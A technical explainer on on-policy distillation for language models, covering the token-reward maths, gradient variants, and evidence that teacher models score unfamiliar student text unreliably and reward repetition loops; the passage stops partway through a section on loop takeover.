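# Unreliable teacher feedback on unfamiliar student text in on-policy distillation

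## What does the teacher do in on-policy distillation, and where can its scores go wrong?

On-policy distillation trains a language model, called the student, on text that the student writes, using the probabilities of a second model, the teacher, as the target. The teacher is usually larger or more specialised than the student, and its parameters stay fixed. Developers use the method to transfer a large model's abilities to one that is cheaper to run, or to merge several specialist models into one.

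A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the tokens written so far, together called the prefix, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until the model produces an end token or the answer reaches a length limit. A rollout is one complete answer sampled this way during training.

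The same network can also score text that it did not write. Given a finished answer, it computes in a single pass the probability it would have assigned to each token at its position. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it.

### Why students train on their own text

In the older, simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. The student therefore trains on prefixes the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, further mistakes become more likely, because its training data don't cover that kind of text or show how to recover from its own errors. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

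*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea of collecting feedback on the states a learner visits to DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning algorithm. If a learner imitates an expert with a small error ε on the expert's own states, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT² in the worst case, because one mistake can spoil all the steps after it. Asking the expert about the states the learner visits improves on this if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can fit the expert's advice there. A language model used as the teacher does not automatically have this ability to recover.

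Two papers brought the approach to language models in June 2023. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters to match their teachers over whole answers. In its tests with a small GPT-2 student, excess error kept growing with answer length under the older methods, but stopped growing after about 150 tokens under the new one. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general method, GKD, which trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each prefix of the student's text. Across summarisation, translation and arithmetic, GKD students improved on their starting points 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as students trained with the older methods. Both methods can also mix in text that the student did not write alone.

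The technique has since spread to large models. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers used it or a closely related method. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it distilled more than ten specialist teachers into a single student. A large part of the technique's appeal is that it needs less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces figures from the Qwen3 team for a model that began at 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

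### One training step

In the implementation that Thinking Machines Lab describes, a step has four parts.

1. The student samples rollouts for a batch of prompts, and the software records the log of the probability that the student gave each token it drew.
2. The teacher processes the same rollouts and returns the log of its own probability for each of those tokens, given the same prefix.
3. The software subtracts the student's figure from the teacher's. The result is the token reward, which many papers call the advantage.
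4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update changes the student's parameters. It pushes up the probability of tokens with a positive reward and pushes down the probability of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the reward.

The updated student then writes new rollouts and the cycle repeats. In symbols, write $c_t$ for the prefix at position $t$, $y_t$ for the token that the student drew there, $\pi$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's. The token reward is

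$$r_t = \log q(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid c_t).$$

Suppose the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3. With natural logarithms, the reward is log 0.3 − log 0.5, or about −0.51, and the update makes the token less likely at that prefix. If the teacher had given it 0.001, the reward would have been about −6.2, so one token with a very low teacher probability can outweigh a dozen tokens like the first. When the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero, however good or bad the token is.

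No part of the step checks the answer. A correct token and a mistaken one receive the same reward if the teacher and student assign them the same pair of probabilities. Training therefore needs no answer key, and developers can train on unfinished rollouts because each token has its reward as soon as the teacher has scored it.

### Reverse KL and the teacher as a reward model

The quantity that these updates reduce is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. At a fixed prefix $c$ it is a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

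$$D(c) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi(v \mid c)}{q(v \mid c)}.$$

$D(c)$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weights $\pi(v \mid c)$ are the student's probabilities, so $D(c)$ is the average token reward with its sign reversed. The average reward at any prefix is therefore never above zero. In practice, Fu and colleagues found that most sampled tokens received a negative reward at the start of training.

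Forward KL, the more traditional choice, weights the disagreements by the teacher's probabilities instead. It penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, so a student too small to match the teacher's whole range ends up putting probability on text that the teacher would never produce. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing what the teacher finds unlikely, and puts little weight on options that the student rarely produces. Under reverse KL, a student that can copy only part of the teacher's range tends to concentrate on one part and imitate it well.

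Splitting the logarithm gives a second reading of the same formula:

$$-D(c) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid c)\,\log q(v \mid c) \;+\; H(\pi(\cdot \mid c)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the student's distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Minimising reverse KL at a prefix is therefore the same as maximising the expected log probability under the teacher plus the student's entropy. With the first term alone, the best student would always write the teacher's single most likely token. The entropy term is what moves the optimum to an exact copy of the teacher's distribution.

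Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, conclude that the teacher acts as an implicit reward model. In reinforcement learning, a reward model is a network that scores a model's outputs so that training can favour the high-scoring ones, and here $\log q$ provides the score. Gu and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion in 2023 by treating the teacher as an expert whose hidden reward one tries to infer. If distillation is seen as imitation, the natural way to judge a teacher is by how well it writes, but for a reward model it matters more how well its probabilities rank the student's text. A teacher could write well and still rank that text poorly.

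### Sampled-token, top-k and full-vocabulary variants

The sum in $D(c)$ runs over the whole vocabulary, but the training step above used only one teacher probability per position, the one for the token the student sampled. This is sampled-token distillation, the common variant. Full-vocabulary distillation computes the entire sum at every prefix. Top-k distillation compares the two models on a short list of candidate tokens. Fu and colleagues, for instance, use the 32 tokens that the teacher ranks highest and rescale both models' probabilities so that each set sums to one on the list.

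A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows the difference. Token A is the one from the earlier example. The last two columns give the push on each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Token reward | Push, full vocabulary | Push when the student draws A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.51 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 | +0.26 | +0.15 |
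| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The full-vocabulary update lowers A and C and raises B, in line with the teacher's probabilities. The sampled-token update uses only the comparison for A, which the student made too likely. It lowers A and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion to the student's probabilities, so C rises even though the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does. Over many draws, the sampled-token update averages out to the full-vocabulary update. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) proves the general result that the sampled-token update is an unbiased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient at a fixed prefix. A single draw can still push probabilities the wrong way, and DeepSeek's engineers blame the resulting noise for unstable training.

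*DeepSeek-V4* uses the full vocabulary for that reason, but with more than 100,000 tokens and more than ten teachers, storing every probability at every position was infeasible. The system instead stores only the output of each teacher's last internal layer and rebuilds the full set of scores from it when updating the student. Top-k needs much less storage, but it changes the objective. In the version used by Fu and colleagues, the objective does not directly raise or lower the probabilities of tokens outside the top k.

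Seeing the full distribution also leaves one limit of reverse KL in place. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the gradient with respect to the logit of token $v$ as

$$\pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} - D\right].$$

Because the push on each token is multiplied by $\pi(v)$, a token that the student almost never writes gets almost no push, however strongly the teacher favours it. For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens and the teacher gives one of them probability 0.9 while the student gives it 0.0001, the upward push on that token is about 0.001, far smaller than any entry in the table. This is one reason developers usually fine-tune the student on good answers before distillation.

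The variants differ in how precisely they compare the student's distribution with the teacher's at a prefix, but none of them changes the prefix itself. If the teacher's probabilities there are a poor guide, the full-vocabulary version trains the student to match them more exactly.

### Crediting a token for what follows it

The updates so far treat each prefix as fixed, yet the student's earlier tokens decided which prefix it reached. A more complete objective is the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for an answer of $T$ tokens is simply the sum of its token rewards. Write $s_t$ for the gradient of $\log \pi(y_t \mid c_t)$, the direction in which the parameters must move to make the sampled token more likely. Following Fu and colleagues, with the sign turned so that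 the result is the direction of improvement, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t'=1}^{T} r_{t'}\right)\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)\right].$$

Multiplied out, this pairs every $s_t$ with every reward in the answer, earlier ones included. The earlier ones drop out on average. They are already settled by the time the student draws token $t$, and $s_t$ itself averages to zero at any prefix, because the probabilities sum to one and raising some must lower others. What remains is the sequence-level gradient:

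$$g_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\right) s_t\right].$$

The token-level gradient keeps only the first reward in each bracket:

$$g_{\text{tok}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, s_t\right].$$

The token-level and sequence-level updates differ in whether they account for a token's effect on later prefixes. Suppose a student finishes a solution and then writes "Wait", which leads to five hundred tokens of pointless rechecking. The token-level update for "Wait" compares only the two models' probabilities at that position. The sequence-level update adds up the rewards of the five hundred later tokens and assigns the total to "Wait".

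Fu and colleagues explain why most developers accept this omission. If no token reward and no $s_t$ exceeds some fixed magnitude, the token-level estimate is a sum of $T$ bounded terms, so its magnitude grows at most as $T$ and its variance at most as $T^2$. The sequence-level estimate is the product of two such sums, so its magnitude can grow as $T^2$ and its variance as $T^4$. Lengthening answers from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies the token-level variance bound by 100 and the sequence-level variance bound by 10,000. These worst-case bounds are a poor guide to typical noise. The assumption behind them can also fail, because a log ratio has no lower limit unless the developer clips it.

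Some small experiments also support the token-level approach. Fu and colleagues trained a network of about 4,000 parameters to move a point along a line towards a target, and varied a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, from 0 (token-level) to 1 (sequence-level). At 0, the point reached its target in all three repetitions. At 1, it often drifted and settled in the wrong region, and in several runs the gradient's variance stayed at least ten times higher at high discounts than at low ones. This toy experiment is weak evidence about language models, but Thinking Machines Lab also found no practical gain from discounts above zero. However, Song and Zheng describe later work in which counting all future rewards made the student's distribution collapse quickly, while an intermediate discount did better than either extreme.

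The sequence-level gradient is biased as well as less stable. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that it is equivalent to a token-level update towards an altered teacher, whose probabilities lean towards tokens after which the student and the teacher agree. The paper calls this future agreement bias. Including later rewards helps only if the teacher's scores for those later tokens are informative. In the example above, if the teacher can predict the five hundred tokens of rechecking perfectly once they have begun, their rewards are close to zero and "Wait" receives almost no penalty.

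### Prefixes the teacher would not produce

A teacher learns its probabilities from human-written text, selected model answers and often its own rollouts. The student's rollouts are not part of this data and, especially early in the student's training, contain mistakes, odd formatting and lines of argument that a stronger model would not begin. A prefix is off-distribution if the student produces it often but the teacher would produce it rarely or never. The teacher still assigns a probability to every possible next token after such a prefix, because the last step of the network turns any scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These probabilities don't show whether the teacher is extrapolating beyond its training data.

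The teacher's scores also depend on all the preceding text. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student, a 4-billion-parameter model, treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that solves the problem when it writes its own answer, gave low probability to the tokens that began the wrong approach. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. If the teacher had also failed to penalize the earlier tokens, its later scores would not have made up for the omission.

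Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view. A low value is a reasonable goal on text familiar to the teacher. The guarantee is much weaker on an off-distribution prefix, where the teacher's probabilities are a guess about how unfamiliar text continues. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues explicitly assumed that the student already writes well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. This assumption is the counterpart of DAgger's condition that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. The loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at each prefix the student reaches, but no term tests whether the teacher's probabilities are meaningful there. If a rollout degenerates into nonsense and both models assign nearly the same probabilities to what comes next, the reverse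 KL at that point is close to zero, as it would be for a perfect answer.

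## How reliable is a teacher on text it would not have written?

A teacher can be reliable on a student's text in two senses. It can take over an unfinished answer and reach the correct result, or it can give higher token rewards to good text than to bad. A teacher that solves problems well from scratch is not guaranteed to be reliable in either sense. Researchers have measured both, almost entirely on mathematics, where software can check the final answer.

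### Can the teacher finish what the student began?

Researchers test a teacher's reliability on student text by cutting a student's answer short, having the teacher complete it and checking the result. This test is directly relevant to distillation because the teacher completes the answer by sampling from the same next-token probabilities that the student is trained to match. If a student matched those probabilities exactly at every prefix from the cut onwards, it would complete the answer correctly as often as the teacher does.

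Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O2PD*, ran the test on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Working alone, the student solved 73.8% and the teacher 85.8%. The researchers then had each model continue from the other's opening. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's opening grew longer, and the student's accuracy rose as the teacher's opening grew longer.

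Part of this pattern follows from the design. When the opening is the whole answer, nothing remains to write, so the teacher's curve has to end at the student's 73.8% and the student's curve at the teacher's 85.8%. Even a teacher that handled the student's text well would therefore show some decline. The more informative measures are how early the teacher's accuracy falls and how far it stays above the student's.

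*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both. The experimenters took one student answer to each problem in five sets of competition mathematics, cut it at four points and drew 16 teacher completions from each cut. The Qwen3-4B teacher continued text from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher continued text from a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family. The baseline is the student continuing its own unfinished answers. These continuations are ordinary samples from the student, so their average accuracy is the same wherever the cut falls. If the teacher's completions were no more accurate, copying the teacher from the cut onwards would not make the student more accurate.

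| Share of student's answer kept | Qwen3-4B teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (teacher alone) | 60.99% | 46.63% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 40.32% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 37.08% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 37.73% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 36.51% |
| Student alone | 12.49% | 29.58% |

By 90% of the way through the student's answer, Qwen3-4B's lead over its student had shrunk from 48.5 points to 9.9, and the DeepSeek teacher's from 17.1 to 6.9. The first quarter of the answer accounts for 73% of Qwen3-4B's total fall and 62% of the DeepSeek teacher's, so both teachers lost reliability mostly near the start rather than gradually over a long answer.

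Part of Qwen3-4B's sudden drop may reflect a change of mode rather than confusion about the mathematics. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. On its own, Qwen3-4B scored 72.08% on AIME24 in this experiment but only 23.33% in the evaluation by Zu and colleagues, which suggests that it reasoned at length in the first case and not in the second. An opening written by a base model could make it answer directly, though this explanation is untested. Its AIME24 score was 38.33% with a quarter of the student's answer in place and 25.00% with nine tenths, which is close to the 23.33% in the evaluation by Zu and colleagues.

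A teacher may also fail to complete a student's answer because the problem is hard. Comparing the teacher with itself on the same problems controls for their basic difficulty, but a student's mistakes may leave a position from which any model would struggle. A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that this is not the main cause of the failures. After reinforcement learning on unfinished student answers, the same Qwen3-4B model completed 47.68% of the answers correctly from identical prefixes at the 90% mark, although its accuracy from scratch had dropped to 54.39%. A model of the same size could therefore regain about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

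The experiment has no control in which the teacher continues its own unfinished answers, so Zhang and colleagues caution that the effect of the student's text is hard to separate from the effect of length. Their argument about the student's baseline fills much of this gap because it also applies to the teacher. A teacher that continues its own text is producing an ordinary sample, so its average accuracy would not change with the position of the cut, however long the text before it. It remains unclear whether the student's mistakes or its unfamiliar way of writing lowers the teacher's accuracy.

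Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, provide evidence that a student's mistakes make the teacher less reliable. They sampled answers from Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on four mathematics datasets, sorted them by whether the final answer was correct, cut them off at different lengths, and had the teacher complete them. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly on the incorrect answers but stayed stable or rose on the correct ones.

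Here too, the design forces accuracy toward 100% in the correct group and zero in the incorrect group as the kept part approaches the whole answer. Problem difficulty is a weaker explanation than before, however, because this was self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student with a reference solution added to its prompt. Even with the correct final answer in its prompt, the teacher reached that answer less often in the incorrect group when more of the student's text was kept. The setup provides little evidence about unfamiliar style, since the teacher and student write in much the same way.

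Completion accuracy measures whether the teacher reaches the right answer, but distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for each token. A teacher might score well on this test even if it follows a student's mistake for fifty tokens before correcting it, giving high probability to bad reasoning along the way. Another teacher might give low probability to an arithmetic slip but be unable to finish the problem. The test shows that a teacher's accuracy from scratch overstates what the student can gain by copying it in the middle of an answer, but it doesn't show which token rewards are wrong.

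### Do the token rewards favour correct answers?

Token rewards are hard to check directly because nobody has a reliable verdict on every intermediate step. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, therefore looked only at the final-answer tokens, which software can check. They counted a reward as noisy if it was negative on a correct answer or positive on an incorrect one. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one correct and one incorrect answer from Qwen3-1.7B and scored both with three larger Qwen3 teachers.

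The sign of the teacher's reward disagreed with correctness in 30.6% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% for the 30-billion one and 50.6% for the 235-billion one. Half the sampled answers were correct, so a coin toss would disagree 50% of the time. The smallest teacher's rewards carried information about correctness, since they were negative on 59.2% of incorrect answers but only 20.4% of correct ones. The largest teacher's sign disagreed about half the time because its rewards were negative on nearly all answers, including 96.6% of incorrect ones and 97.8% of correct ones.

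The strongest teacher does worst overall, but its extra errors all come from correct answers. On incorrect answers, the share with a misleading positive reward fell from 40.8% with the smallest teacher to 3.4% with the largest. Ding and Zhang attribute the overall pattern to a growing mismatch between the student's text and what the teacher would write as the teacher becomes more capable. A token reward depends on the exact wording, so a correct answer can score badly if the teacher would have laid it out differently.

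Fu and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that some teachers concentrate their probability on very few tokens, so even modest differences from the student produce large rewards. Suppose two phrasings are equally good and the student uses each half the time. A teacher that almost always uses the first would give the second a large negative reward, even if it is no worse at mathematics than a teacher with a mild preference. Whether this explains the Qwen3 results is unknown. Three teachers from one family are also too few to establish a general rule about size.

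Ding and Zhang apply the sign test only to the final answer. This avoids a common objection to judging every token by the outcome, which is that a wrong solution contains many sound steps and positive rewards for them would count as noise. But a wrong answer can follow predictably from the working before it, as in the ice-cube example. In that case, a positive reward shows only that the teacher can predict the text. The test does not cover the earlier step that led to the wrong answer.

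The test also doesn't account for the size of the rewards. In the same setup with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, 29.2% of all token rewards were exactly zero and 51.7% were smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. If the student gives a digit a probability of 0.9999 and the teacher gives it 0.9998, the reward is negative, but the update is negligible. Such tiny differences are likely in final answers that follow predictably from the working. This may partly explain why students improved about as much when Ding and Zhang trained them only on rollouts with noisy rewards.

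Training can raise a token's logit even when its reward is sizeable and negative, because the full-vocabulary update raises the logit of any token whose reward is above the average at that prefix. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02. The reward for the first token is −0.04, but the average is −0.33, so the update raises the first token's logit. In sampled-token distillation, a single draw of that token would still lower its logit.

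A teacher's rewards can therefore rank correct answers above incorrect ones even when their signs don't indicate which answers are correct. A teacher whose reward was −0.1 on every correct answer and −2 on every incorrect one would get a disagreement rate of 50%, although its rewards separated the two groups perfectly. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) reports that in two actual self-distillation setups, the rewards added up to a negative total on more than 99% of correct answers. The rate of 50.6% for the largest Qwen3 teacher shows that the sign of its rewards is useless as a guide to correctness, but it doesn't show whether the rewards were less negative on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

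### Ranking whole answers

A ranking test addresses that question by comparing scores instead of checking signs. The usual measure is the AUC. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher teacher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

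Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the largest such comparison here, in *When and Where to Trust the Teacher*. They saved 19 versions of a student at different points in its distillation, sampled eight answers from each version to each of 150 prompts, and scored each answer by its average token reward. When one correct and one incorrect answer to the same prompt were compared, the teacher's ranking favored the incorrect one in 39.1% to 50.8% of pairs, depending on the version. That is at best a modest improvement on chance, which would give 50%.

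They also checked whether the teacher gave higher scores to better reasoning when both answers were correct or both were wrong. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the reasoning without seeing the scores, and the teacher's scores agreed with its judgments in 56.8% of 347 pairs. That figure depends on how good the judge is, but it gives no sign that the teacher's scores reflected differences in quality that the check on final answers had missed.

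Some of this weakness would appear even with an excellent teacher. Token rewards shrink as the student gets closer to matching the teacher. If the two matched exactly, every pair would tie and the AUC would be 0.5. Poor ranking late in training may therefore mean only that the student has little left to learn from this teacher.

Averaging rewards over an answer also hides local information. If a 2,000-token answer contains one decisive error with a reward of −6, the error lowers the average by 0.003. A difference in style that lowers another answer's reward by 0.01 per token would outweigh it, even though the teacher clearly penalized the error. A wrong solution may also consist mostly of good tokens that deserve their rewards. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) ranked answers by how far the teacher and student diverged in a self-distillation experiment,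 and found an AUC close to 0.5 in most settings. The paper treats this as a coarse diagnostic, because a model can learn usefully from individual tokens even if whole answers are ranked poorly.

A high AUC can also be misleading. In one of the tasks in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), wrong answers were much longer than correct ones, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.71. A teacher score could reach the same AUC by tracking length, without reflecting the quality of the reasoning. Comparing answers to the same problem controls for problem difficulty but not for answer length.

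When the ranking does fail, style is a plausible cause. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scored a fixed pool of AIME24 answers both by the teacher's log probability and by rubrics (written criteria for a good solution). The rubric scores tracked correctness better. The paper suggests that high teacher probability can favour fluent but flawed reasoning over correct reasoning in a different style. The test used the teacher's log probability without subtracting the student's, so it shows a weakness in one term of the token reward.

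### Where in an answer do the two models disagree?

Other measurements track how the gap between teacher and student changes over the course of an answer, but not which model is right. Fu and colleagues grouped sampled tokens by position, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model built from it, as the teacher. In several of the later groups, the gaps in log probability varied more, with more extreme values and a longer tail of tokens to which the teacher assigned very low probability. They suggest that the two models' predictions diverge further as a rollout gets longer.

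Zu and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. In their experiments, the average mismatch was largest near the start of an answer and declined from there, both before and after training. The two results are compatible, because the average mismatch can fall while the largest mismatches grow. Most late tokens may be easy to predict from the long text before them, while the models differ enormously on a few. The studies also used different model pairs and measured mismatch differently. One used only the token that the student sampled, and the other compared the models over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

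Wang and colleagues averaged the teacher's entropy from the start of each answer up to a given token, separately for correct and incorrect answers. The two curves nearly coincided at first, but after they crossed for the last time, at about 100 tokens in the training data, the teacher was more uncertain on incorrect answers. The paper uses this finding to decide which tokens to leave out of the loss. However, only answers that reach a position contribute to its average, so later positions over-represent long answers, which may come from harder problems or from rollouts that have already gone wrong. The same caution applies to the late gaps that Fu and colleagues measured.

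A wide gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities may arise because the teacher is unreliable on unfamiliar text, or because it has correctly given a bad step a low probability. A narrow gap doesn't show that the teacher is reliable, since the two models can also agree on how a bad answer continues.

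## Why does repetition score well with a teacher that never writes it?

A repetition loop, in which the student writes the same phrase or passage again and again, is the clearest case of two models agreeing on how a bad answer continues. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, found that the teacher Qwen3-8B rarely repeated itself when it started from the original problem. It did so more often when it continued a student's text from around the point where the student had begun to repeat a paragraph.

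These results are consistent because the probability of writing a loop is the probability of starting it multiplied by the probability of continuing it. A capable model seldom starts one. But in on-policy distillation the student has already started the loop, so the teacher's later scores depend only on how likely it is to continue the loop. That probability can be close to one even if the teacher would almost never produce the whole answer itself.

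### Self-reinforcing repetition

Language models assign a phrase a higher probability when it has just appeared in the text, and each further copy raises that probability more. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) made the main quantitative study of this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, fed it sentences copied 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

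A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability then climbed almost steadily with further copies until it levelled off. This happened even with random strings, so the effect does not depend on the text making sense. The probability of real sentences started higher, rose faster and reached high values after a few copies.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut. After "I love oranges. I love", it can find the earlier "I love" and copy the word that followed. They infer this shortcut from the output probabilities they measured. Such copying is often useful because names and set phrases recur in real documents. But whole sentences repeated back to back make up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus, so a model presumably has very few examples of when to stop copying.

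The effect is strongest under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) finds that random sampling weakens it considerably. Rollouts in on-policy distillation normally use random sampling, so the student has some chance of leaving a loop at every token, and loops tend to last longer when that chance is smaller.

### What does a current teacher do inside a loop?

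In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly in on-policy distillation. They extracted the repeating unit from looping rollouts and built prefixes with different numbers of copies of it. They then compared the student's and teacher's predictions on the same following tokens. With sixteen copies in the prefix, the KL divergence between the two models was 63 times smaller, and the teacher's entropy was also lower. In one rollout, the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant." over and over. Both models ranked the same token first at every position examined, and the median divergence was 0.0004.

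They also had the Qwen3-8B teacher continue the student's repetitive answers. They selected answers in which at least 30% of the tokens belonged to a repetitive region, cut each one 200 tokens after the repetition began, and let the teacher write 256 more tokens. They counted the loop as preserved if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in the teacher's text had already appeared in the last 256 tokens of the student's. The teacher preserved it in 93% of cases. This test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the figure probably overstates how often the teacher would stay in the loop under random sampling. It does show that copying was usually the teacher's most likely continuation.

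Fu and colleagues show the same behaviour token by token. In one example, the student falls into a loop, and the teacher's probabilities for the repeated tokens stay close to the student's, so the token rewards barely penalise the loop. In a longer example from their training runs, the student's text gets worse gradually. After the student has effectively reached an answer, the teacher still gives high probability to fillers such as "implies". The student later repeats "wait" and eventually writes malformed text that switches into Chinese, and the teacher still gives many of those tokens high probability. Fu and colleagues note that some of the needless continuation may reflect the teacher's own habits, since it is a reasoning model that writes at length. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common the problem is.

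Loops can score well before any training has reinforced them. Cui and colleagues used rewards from a Qwen3-4B teacher to rank answers that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had written before any distillation. The top tenth included answers that consisted almost entirely of one repeated string, though these too are selected examples.

### How the update lengthens a loop

Suppose the student is in a loop and gives the repeating token a probability of 0.90, while the teacher gives it 0.99. If the student repeats, the token reward is log(0.99/0.90), or +0.095. If it leaves the loop, the reward is log(0.01/0.10), or −2.30, treating all other tokens as a single alternative. Training therefore makes repeating more likely.

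The table shows the student as it approaches the teacher. The push is the average amount by which training raises the repeating token's logit, calculated as in the full-vocabulary update.

| Student's probability of repeating | Reward for repeating | Reward for leaving | Average push towards repeating | Chance of staying for 100 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.095 | −2.30 | 0.216 | 0.00003 |
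| 0.95 | +0.041 | −1.61 | 0.078 | 0.006 |
| 0.98 | +0.010 | −0.69 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

If the student's chance of staying in the loop at each token rises by nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, it becomes more than 10,000 times as likely to stay for another 100 tokens. The average time to leave rises from 10 tokens to 100.

Most of the push toward repetition comes from the teacher penalising the student for leaving the loop. In the first row, the student repeats nine times out of ten, but each repetition adds little because its reward is small and the token is already likely. The one draw in ten that leaves the loop receives −2.30 and accounts for about 96% of the average push. This penalty is correct under the teacher's predictions, since after several copies another copy really is the most likely next text.

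### When the two models agree

The last row of the table poses a problem for this explanation. Once the student matches the teacher exactly, every token reward is zero, and so is the expected update. Training then neither encourages nor discourages a loop on which the models agree, so agreement alone cannot explain why loops would keep spreading.

Training pushes the student towards repetition only while the teacher gives repetition a higher probability than the student does, which has to be checked for each pair of models. If the numbers were reversed, so that the student repeated with probability 0.99 and the teacher with 0.90, leaving the loop would score +2.30 and training would shorten the loop. The push should also fade as the student's probability of repeating rises towards the teacher's.

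Once the push has faded, the student receives no penalty for having entered the loop, because the token-level update doesn't account for how earlier tokens led to a prefix. The token that starts the loop can receive a negative reward if the teacher gives it a low probability, but hundreds of tokens with rewards near zero may follow that single correction.

Counting later rewards, as the sequence-level objective does, would only partly fill this gap, because the penalty for entering a loop disappears as loops become harder to leave. The rewards from entering the loop to leaving it add up to about −1.4 on average in the first row of the table, −0.2 in the third row, even though the loop lasts five times as long, and zero in the last row.

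Loops also take up a growing share of the training text, because a looping answer usually runs until it reaches the length limit. Suppose seven of eight rollouts finish after 1,000 tokens, while the eighth starts looping at its 1,000th token and continues to a limit of 8,000. The loop then makes up 7,000 of the 15,000 tokens in the batch. If the software averages the loss over all tokens, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, each token outside the loop has just over half the weight it would have had if all eight answers had finished at 1,000. Even a loop with no reward would therefore weaken the training signal from the rest of the batch.

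### How quickly loops take over

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, followed this process through training on about 13,000 mathematics problems. They used three pairs of models:

- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B as the teacher
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B as the teacher

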